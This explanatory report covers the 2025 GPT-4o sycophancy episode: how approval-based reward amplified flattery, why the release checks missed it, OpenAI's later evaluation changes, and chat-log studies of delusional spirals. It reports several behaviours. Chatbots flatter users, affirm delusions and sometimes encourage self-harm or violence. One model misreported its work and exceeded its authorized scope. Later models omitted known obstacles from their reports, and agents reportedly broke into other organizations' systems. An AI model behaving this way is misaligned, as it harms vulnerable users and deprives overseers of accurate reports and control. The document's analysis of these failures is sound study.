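In both experiments, people rated the approving replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also became surer that they had been in the right (by 62% in the first experiment and 25% in the second) and less willing to apologize or make amends (by 28% and 10%). In the version published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 people, in which even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility.

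A 9% difference is only about half a point on a seven-point scale. But reinforcement learning repeatedly compares replies and shifts the model towards the ones that score higher, so a small, consistent difference can have a large effect.

The live experiment has a weakness as evidence that people love flattery. Its disapproving model was instructed to treat the user's conduct as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever that conduct was, so people may simply have disliked being condemned, sometimes unfairly. A tactful reply that presented both sides might have scored as well as the approving one, but neither of the two experiments in the 2025 version tested one.

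Participants used words like "objective" and "fair" to describe the model about as often in the approving condition as in the disapproving one. If ChatGPT's users are similar, many of those who gave a thumbs-up to flattery thought they had received a fair opinion.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how readily 11 models, including the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, took the user's side. On posts where the Reddit forum had found the poster at fault, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. So a tendency to agree was common well before OpenAI added its thumbs signal. Under the formula, a reward can amplify this tendency only if the model already has it.

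Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, are more sceptical that human ratings teach models to flatter. They object that researchers often measure sycophancy simply as agreement, even though some agreement is deserved. They examined three collections of human comparisons, including Anthropic's HH-RLHF, the collection behind Sharma and colleagues' result. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user and to judge whether the user's claim was valid.

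Each margin below is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

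The overall preference for agreement is weak, and ties were the most common result in all three collections. Much of the preference comes from cases like the second row, where agreeing was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that people generally like agreement and models learn it from them.

The last row, which covers invalid moral and interpersonal claims, is less reassuring. Voters in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put questions to two models and vote for the better answer, favoured agreement with these claims by 23.4 percentage points. Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because ordinary users judge answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, which was designed to study differences in values, annotators from five countries slightly preferred answers that pushed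 back.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters would, because someone with a mistaken belief will usually prefer a reply that agrees with it. If so, thumbs ratings are an especially risky signal, since the rater is always the user. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits the conjecture. HH-RLHF fits it less well, since its workers rated replies as if they had written the requests themselves, yet favoured agreement with invalid moral claims by only 3.4 points. The collections differ in many other ways, and neither study tested the conjecture directly.

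Even if ratings favour agreement only when it is right, a reward model might learn the simpler rule that agreement is good. This could happen if most of the claims in the collection are valid, and the model might then reward agreement with the invalid ones too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it.

### When training amplifies the preference

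Shapira and colleagues work out what has to be true of a reward for training to increase sycophancy. Consider a prompt in which the user is mistaken, and sort the replies that the starting model might write into those that agree with the mistake and those that correct it. Let $A$ be 1 for a reply that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Under the drift-penalty formula, the probability of agreement changes by

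$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\left(A,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\right)}{\text{average of } e^{\,r/\beta}}$$

where both the covariance and the average run over the starting model's replies. Agreement increases if the replies that agree tend to have large values of $e^{r/\beta}$, and decreases if the corrections do. In the last row of the candle table the expression comes to 34 percentage points, which is the rise from 20% to 54%.

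If training pushes gently, agreement increases if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. If it pushes hard, averages can mislead, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few replies with the highest scores. Suppose that every correction scores 0.7, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.6 and the tenth, which is especially charming, scores 1.2. The average for agreement is 0.66, so the reward seems to favour corrections. With a $\beta$ of 2, training leaves agreement close to its starting level of 20%. With a $\beta$ of 0.2, it raises agreement to 31% because of the charming replies. A developer who checked only the average scores would not expect this increase.

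The reward model predicts raters' choices, and it can learn to score agreement above correction, or the reverse, only from comparisons between the two. The strength of each preference also matters. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time in nine such pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the user's mistake is glaring. Raters lean towards agreement in most pairs, yet the reward model will on average score corrections higher, because the formula that turns choices into scores gives the one near-unanimous preference more weight than the nine narrow ones combined. A few raters who reliably catch serious errors can therefore do a lot of good.

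Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a wrong belief from the user, such as a hesitant suggestion of an incorrect answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The correcting replies scored higher for the rest, which fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that truth and agreement both raise a reply's ratings.

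They then tested whether this predicts behaviour, using a method called best-of-N. A model writes N replies to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means more pressure towards high scores. As N grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where the reward had favoured agreement and decreased on the others, so an average over all prompts could hide both changes.

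The mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect optimization. The experiment dealt with factual errors, where a correction is easy to recognize, and used replies from a model instructed to either agree with the user or correct them. A user who wants approval for a bad business plan is a harder case. OpenAI has not published its reward models, so nobody outside the company can calculate for which prompts they would have made agreement more likely in April.

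As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep training from increasing such agreement. In the last row of the candle example, the penalty would be 0.31, and flattery would return to 20%. It would not fall to 1%, because the method only stops training from increasing flattery. The method also depends on a reliable detector of misplaced agreement, and training would tend to exploit that detector's mistakes as well.

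### AI judges, fresher data and memory

Developers also use language models to score replies, and these could cause the same problem as human raters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that explicit rules or supervision by other models could avoid people's biases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues show how those biases might return. They asked a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to write scoring guidelines for values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guidelines for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

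They then used such guidelines to train a small Llama model. For each of 20 values, they trained one version on guidelines that promoted the value and another on guidelines that promoted its opposite. After ten steps of training, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points higher in the versions trained on guidelines that promoted the values. After 1,000 steps the gap was 2.95 points, and it was in the same direction for all 20 values.

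The researchers had picked those values because they seemed likely to have this effect, while values picked at random sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it. So the experiment shows that well-meant guidelines can teach a model to agree too much, but not how often they do. OpenAI scores replies partly by how well they fit its Model Spec, which forbids flattery. It has not made public how its scorers weigh that rule against the Spec's requirements for warmth and helpfulness.

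OpenAI never explained how fresher data could have contributed to the April failure, but Nie and colleagues describe an effect that might be relevant. Their chatbot's emoji use rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per reply over 120 training steps, even though they had hidden all emojis from the reward model so that it could not reward them. They concluded that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. OpenAI's new model could have picked up flattery in a similar way if the fresh data included recent ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4o was already flattering people. This is speculation, since OpenAI has not said what the data contained.

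OpenAI said it had seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested something similar on 14 models, including GPT-4o. They wrote prompts for invented people, each designed to draw out undeserved agreement, and sometimes put a one-paragraph profile of the person before the prompt. Adding the profile increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the extra text alone does not explain the increase.

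The profile mattered less when a long conversation separated it from the prompt. The people and prompts were synthetic, and a tidy paragraph is probably easier for a model to use than the scattered facts that ChatGPT saves, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. A thumbs reward changes the model during training, so restoring an older model undoes the change, whereas a profile influences the model as it writes a reply. If ChatGPT's saved memories work the same way, the rollback could not have removed their effect, because the earlier version would receive them too.

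## Why the release checks let the update through, and how they changed

According to its second post, OpenAI checked the April update before release with offline evaluations, hands-on review by its own experts, safety evaluations and small A/B tests. None of these checks tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as people's emotional reliance on ChatGPT and the model mirroring its user, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

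### What the four checks measured

In an offline evaluation, a model answers a fixed set of prompts and gets a score. OpenAI's evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company used the results as a proxy for how useful people would find the model. The April update did well, even on the tests of behaviour. OpenAI later concluded that the evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy, but it gave no examples of what they contained.

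The test prompts are probably part of the reason the checks missed the sycophancy. Math problems usually don't include a user's beliefs or hopes that a reply could flatter, so a model could answer them correctly and still encourage someone to quit her job to sell candles. The personality tests were more likely to catch the problem, but a scorer looking for warmth might well give a gushing reply full marks.

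In the hands-on review, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend significant time talking with each new model. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check" and uses it to find problems that the automated tests and A/B tests might miss. It was the only check that produced a warning, when some testers reported that the model felt slightly off.

A feeling like that is hard to act on. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) argues that models often feel strange in ways their developers struggle to identify, and that relying on such impressions feels risky. Lambert also suspects that people at the leading companies see less of what an average user sees, because many of them use carefully crafted prompts or special model versions.

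The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but OpenAI had designed most of them around malicious users, such as someone trying to talk the model into helping with a crime. In a sycophantic conversation, the user isn't trying to misuse the model and is often the person at risk. When ChatGPT told someone who had stopped taking medication that it was proud of them, its reply contained no dangerous instructions or banned content, so tests for those would not have caught it.

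OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health, which comes closer to testing for sycophancy. It has not said how the April model scored, and a test built around people asking for advice could easily fail to cover someone who has already made a bad decision and wants congratulations. OpenAI used tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception mostly to track progress over time, and the results did not directly block launches. It did red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, for frontier models and risky new products, so an update it expected to be subtle probably did not qualify.

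Finally, OpenAI ran A/B tests, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage. The users seemed to like the update. OpenAI says the tests missed the sycophancy because they lacked the right signals to show it in enough detail.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version and ten of them are in crisis. If all ten switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by only a tenth of a percentage point, and they might not switch at all. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean summary of published experiments by Cheng and colleagues, includes an exploratory result in which the share of people who apologized or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50% with a flattering model. People were also more eager to return to that model, so an A/B test based on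 ratings and return visits would have recorded an improvement.

### Choosing by approval a second time

OpenAI trained the April model partly on thumbs ratings, then used thumbs ratings in an A/B test to help judge whether the training had worked. If people rate flattering answers more highly, both steps favour flattery. The A/B test therefore optimized for the same proxy a second time, which made it a poor check on the training.

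Suppose a company has trained four candidates to replace an old model, using approval as part of the reward, and that 100 people try each version. Some people get a good answer and approve of it. Others get a bad answer but approve anyway, because it flatters them. (These numbers are invented.)

| Model | Good answer, user approves | Bad answer, user approves | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
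| Old model | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Candidate A | 63 | 6 | 69 |
| Candidate B | 65 | 7 | 72 |
| Candidate C | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| Candidate D | 58 | 21 | 79 |

Candidate D wins the A/B test with 14 more approvals than the old model, even though two fewer people receive a good answer. Training raises the number of people pleased with a bad answer from 5 to an average of 11.5 across the candidates. Choosing the candidate with the most approvals then raises it to 21.

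D wins because the candidates differ much more in how many people they please with bad answers (6 to 21) than in how many they serve well (58 to 65). When a company chooses by the total, the part that varies most tends to decide the result. Filtering the candidates for ability first can make this worse, because the remaining candidates are similar in ability and differ mainly in qualities that nobody tested.

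Recruiting a million users would only make the company more certain that 79% approve of D. The company would need a way to tell the two columns of approvals apart, such as an expert's opinion of whether each answer was good. That opinion would favour candidate B, which comes third in the A/B test.

### The decision to launch HH

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI chose HH, the version it later withdrew, from many versions of GPT-4o made with slightly different training recipes. Engineers narrowed these down to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then tried them on users. Four employees said that people preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The article gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much of this came from flattery and how much from better answers.

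By April 2025, return visits had become an important measure at OpenAI. In early 2023 the company had hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage should matter. When he oversaw the GPT-4o update, his team's metrics included daily and weekly return rates.

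HH still had to pass the vibe check, run by a team called Model Behavior. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had seemed off. It pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. In this account, the team gave its opinion after HH had won the A/B test, which would have made the objection harder to press. OpenAI's post lists the A/B tests last but does not give the order of the checks on this update.

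The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both statements could be literally true. Over-the-top validation is partly a matter of tone, so testers might have described it as a tone problem in a formal review and as sycophancy among themselves. OpenAI also acknowledged, in the same sentence, that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But its post suggests a vague unease, while the employees remembered a problem that had a name and was discussed in its own channel.

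The employees spoke after they knew how HH had turned out, and hindsight can make an earlier warning seem clearer than it was. But OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as faint. Three people gave the concrete detail of the Slack channel, and it seems more likely than not that some staff had correctly identified the fault before launch.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said this was the wrong call. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' vibe checks.

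Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that a company has hundreds of signals to check before a release, and in April nearly all of them looked good. AI researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they naturally trust a score over a gut feeling. If models that feel strange are as common as he says, a company that held back every one of them would release few models.

OpenAI could have investigated the testers' complaint before deciding whether to launch HH or abandon it, because the complaint was specific enough to measure. Someone could have written a few hundred messages in which users described bad plans, sent them to HH and to the existing model, and counted how often each model approved.

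### Why there was no test for a known problem

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI did not already have a test for sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes long reviews of AI companies' safety documents, complained that OpenAI tests for particular faults and not for worrying behaviour in general. He argued that OpenAI should test every Model Spec rule that a model might plausibly break. He also wanted the hands-on testers to have a veto, so that if they objected, anyone who wanted to launch would first have to persuade them.

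Lambert criticises OpenAI for making its training more complicated faster than it expanded its evaluations. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings without adding a test for the behaviour that such a reward might encourage. He attributes this to error, though he writes that a surprising number of respected people in AI believe OpenAI flattered users on purpose and stopped only because of the backlash. One reason he disagrees is that leading people who train models' behaviour at several companies gave him the impression that they were not thinking about user retention.

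This is compatible with what Hill and Valentino-DeVries report about return visits. The people who trained HH could have been thinking only about better answers, while the people who chose it from the candidates were influenced by how often users came back. They could then have chosen a flattering model without anyone wanting flattery.

OpenAI conceded that it had lacked the right evaluations. It also argued that no set of evaluations will catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone. This defence is reasonable for a problem nobody has thought of, but much weaker for sycophancy, which the company had already forbidden in writing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests when HH came out, and that the main lesson it drew was to speed up that work.

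### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's most important promise in the second post was to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each release and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block the release. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B tests looked good.

HH would clearly have been a candidate for blocking under this rule. But OpenAI did not say how strong an impression would have to be to block a launch, or who would make the final decision if the testers' impressions conflicted with the numbers. The same people could weigh the same evidence again and still decide to launch. A veto like the one Mowshowitz wanted would be harder to get around, because the launch would have to wait until the testers were satisfied.

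OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, improve its A/B tests and explain the known limitations of each update. In some cases, it planned to add an "alpha" phase in which users who wanted to give direct feedback could try a model before its release.

Alpha testers might well have objected to HH. Participants in the A/B test had liked it, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out, and people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably have more in common with those vocal users. Alpha testers can also explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a thumbs-down. But testers are less likely to notice harm to someone who is lonely or unwell, because people in that position may not volunteer, or may be happy with what the model tells them.

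### Sycophancy scores after GPT-4o

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025. Its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), included results for sycophancy. OpenAI tested the model on a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad response. It also measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample of replies from early A/B tests.

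| Model | Score on fixed messages (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live tests, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 | No figure |

The checks had improved by August. OpenAI had a launch evaluation for sycophancy and could look for it in A/B tests, instead of relying on whether people liked the replies. The live results were also consistent with the scores on the fixed messages, where the fast model scored 64% lower than GPT-4o.

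It is harder to say how much less sycophantic GPT-5 was, because OpenAI did not explain what a score of 0.145 means in terms of replies. OpenAI also compared GPT-5 with the latest GPT-4o, not with HH, so these figures can't show whether the new test would have stopped the April update.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it can bring back the problem of using the same proxy for training and testing. Suppose a scorer detects lavish compliments but misses replies that fail to challenge a bad plan. Training against it would remove the compliments, and the model would then do very well on a test with the same scorer even if it still left bad plans unchallenged. OpenAI does not say whether it used the same scorer for training and evaluation.

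ChatGPT also continued to use signals of user approval. GPT-5 came with a router, which decides whether the fast model or the reasoning model answers a message. OpenAI said it continuously trained the router on signals including when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. These signals affect which model answers but do not directly train the models' replies, so the risk of sycophancy is smaller than with the thumbs reward.

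In October 2025 OpenAI updated the default model again, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of what the company wanted in sensitive conversations. OpenAI also introduced new evaluation sets, including one for emotional reliance, which had been a research topic outside the release process in April.

### Pressure to grow

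The same month, Turley announced a "Code Orange" to all employees. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI responded by letting people choose a personality, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly".

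The reported memo did not call for more flattery, and a company can attract users in other ways, such as by making its product faster or more accurate. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company looks at whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but people were also more likely to come back to HH. A 5% growth target gives managers a reason to favour whichever candidate brings people back, and the new sycophancy tests are a safeguard only if a bad result can outweigh that incentive.

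### The default models of 2026

OpenAI changed the default models again on 6 August 2026. The contents page of the safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), lists no evaluation of sycophancy, though OpenAI may still run one without publishing it. The report does include long conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, in which a simulated user reacts to the model's replies. These resemble the conversations that went wrong in 2025 more closely than a fixed list of messages does.

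One of the results shows how OpenAI now handles conflicts between checks. In the self-harm simulations, 9.9% of messages from the larger of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, violated OpenAI's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model. OpenAI had made these conversations deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use would be much lower. It released the model because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. It said it would keep monitoring and look into the discrepancy.

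As with HH, one check gave a warning and OpenAI launched after seeing better results from real users. This decision was easier to defend because OpenAI had looked for bad responses in the live tests, rather than only asking whether people were satisfied, and because it disclosed the disagreement on the day of the launch. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, so a live test could still miss a change that a simulation of the worst cases would show. OpenAI did not report how many such conversations its live tests contained.

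On 29 October 2026 OpenAI changed GPT-6 Luna, the default model for free users, to give shorter and less flattering answers, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026). OpenAI measured more factual errors than in the 7 October version on all six of its metrics, though still fewer than in the August model. The overall score on its test of mental health situations fell from 51.7 to 48.7. On its general health test, answers became about 12% shorter on average, and the score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 even after adjusting for length.

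Infobae, citing the technology site Mixed, reports that OpenAI's announcement contained no sample conversations and no comparison of how much the flattery had decreased. OpenAI kept its promise to disclose an update's limitations, but it published less evidence for the drop in flattery than for the rise in errors. It also did not establish whether the extra errors came from the change in tone, the shorter answers or something else.

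Independent tests do not yet fill this gap. Researchers at the technical university of Würzburg-Schweinfurt tested chatbots with 192 questions in which someone describes their manipulative, selfish or reckless behaviour, justifies it and asks whether it is all right. The chatbots objected in about nine cases out of ten, according to *Когато изкуственият интелект се съгласява с нас дори когато грешим*, an article on the Bulgarian broadcaster's website БНТ Новини. They agreed more often in grey areas, such as whether it is acceptable to tell a partner white lies to avoid conflict. Agreeing in those cases is not necessarily sycophantic, since many thoughtful people would say the same.

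Each Würzburg test consisted of one question and one answer, and the models were all at least a year old. According to the article, the newest version of Google's Gemini scores lower on Google's own tests than the level Google considers a sign of a well-balanced system.

Longer conversations can give a different result. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* reports that UNESCO and University College London found many models recall facts about climate change well but abandon them when a user pushes back. The article's writer then tried this on several chatbots. ChatGPT mostly kept to the scientific consensus, but when the writer accused it of being unhelpful and threatened to leave, it apologized for having been "too defensive". One person's informal experiment is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why a test would need to include pressure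 from the user and count undeserved apologies as well as changed answers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

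The model had improved in other ways. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. Training could plausibly improve one at the expense of the other, much as the thumbs reward made GPT-4o more pleasing but less honest. But OpenAI had not yet identified the cause. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the company planned to investigate, keep the same base model for later versions and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour.

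OpenAI had promised this kind of decision in May 2025, when it named deception and reliability as possible reasons to block a launch. But the promise may not have been the deciding factor. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face and other organizations that summer, and the company was publicly calling for slower AI development. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have been hard to justify, whatever the release process required.

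OpenAI also had test results showing what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas HH had scored well and the evidence against it was mainly the opinion of OpenAI's testers. The 2026 decision therefore shows that OpenAI will withhold a capable model when its test results are bad. It doesn't show whether the company would withhold a model because experienced staff dislike it, even if users love it, which was the harder part of the promise.

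OpenAI had by then moved some of its checks earlier. For GPT-6 Astra, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. But a model did not have to match its predecessor on every measure of honesty before release. After shelving GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It acknowledged in its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. On most other alignment evaluations, they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

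In April 2025 the people who had misgivings about HH all worked for OpenAI, which wanted to release it. On 16 November 2026 the company announced that outside organizations would begin assessing its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

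## What the public saw and what stayed in private conversations

HH reached ChatGPT's users within about a day, and its fault was visible in its replies. People didn't need expertise to see that something was wrong when a chatbot called a joke business plan genius.

The change was easier to notice because it was sudden, and daily users could remember how ChatGPT had written the week before. If OpenAI had spread the same change over six months, each version would have seemed much like the last.

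It also mattered that everybody got the same model at once. A person may well believe a chatbot that calls them unusually perceptive, until they see online that it has told thousands of strangers the same thing. Screenshots made this comparison easy, and users could produce new ones at any time. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes people on X and Reddit baiting ChatGPT with absurd questions. One asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize".

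The complaints also reached someone who could act on them, since Altman was reading and answering them on X.

### The people who did not complain

The users in OpenAI's A/B test had liked HH, but they presumably had no strangers' screenshots to compare with their own conversations. Nobody has published a figure for how many people disliked HH after its release. The outcry shows that the fault was easy to recognize, but not that most people objected to it.

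Altman said that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also too sycophantic, though it probably seemed restrained after HH. GPT-4o still remained the default model until August.

In March, Altman and other company leaders had already received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the emails alerted the company to "new behaviour we hadn't seen before". OpenAI released GG on 27 March, so unless the emails all came in the last days of the month, some concerned an even older version.

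These people were thrilled with their conversations, and most would presumably have given a thumbs-up if ChatGPT had asked for a rating.

OpenAI could have looked for such conversations itself but was not yet doing so. Its investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The company had some reason to look. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, its staff argued about Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology for artificial companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher there, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

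In autumn 2024 OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed another 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have made them feel worse, or people who already felt bad may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, the result suggested that the heaviest users' conversations most needed attention.

OpenAI examined a sample of conversations after it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some of these people would have been ill without a chatbot, so the figures do not measure harm that ChatGPT caused.

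### What the private conversations contained

By November 2025 The New York Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

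The crises happened during the conversations, but the count does not establish that the conversations caused them. It also can't be used to estimate how common such crises are, because the reporters looked for cases instead of sampling users. Their article does not sort the cases by GPT-4o version.

The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. One would expect many cases to involve GPT-4o even if it had been no worse than other models, because most ChatGPT users were using it until August 2025.

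Some of the people affected gave researchers their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 users who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, and 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers described 28 kinds of message, such as one in which the chatbot claims to be sentient, and had a Gemini model label every message. On a sample of 560 judgements, its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

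The chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of its messages and misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2%. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Romantic talk may have kept people in the conversation, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to talk that way.

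Moore and colleagues also report that most of the chatbot's messages were sycophantic, putting the share at more than 80% in one passage and more than 70% in another. Their category includes summarizing what the user has just written to show understanding, which the chatbot did in 36.3% of its messages. Good listeners do this too, and it need not involve saying anything false. The 37.5% figure is therefore a better guide to how often the chatbot flattered people.

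The researchers checked by hand every message that the Gemini model had labelled as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed that 69 expressed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven).

The chatbot responded worse to 82 messages about violence towards others, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the rate at which the chatbot encouraged violence as a third in two passages and 17% in another. The lower figure may be a mistake, because it nearly matches the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence.

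Users or their families volunteered all 19 logs because something had gone wrong. The logs can show what such conversations were like but not how often ordinary ones go the same way, and the results do not separate HH from other versions of GPT-4o. The selection also shows how private the problem was, since the researchers could read these messages only because someone chose to share them after the damage.

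### Testing from outside

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested other models on logs from 18 users. They chose 589 stretches of conversation, usually about 20 messages long, in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. At each user message, they gave a different model the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. They then returned to the original log, so a sensible reply could not change the user's later messages.

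| Model | Replies with delusional content | Sycophantic replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |

"Delusional content" here includes endorsing a user's delusion and claiming to be conscious. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor on both measures, and the much newer GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-4o. But every model the researchers tested produced some of the behaviour. They deliberately picked bad conversations, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but far too high as estimates of everyday use.

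They also found that with 350 more messages from earlier in the log, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This fits an earlier comparison by Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford, in which GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long exchange. A tester who sends a chatbot one alarming message may get a much better answer than someone who has been talking to it for weeks.

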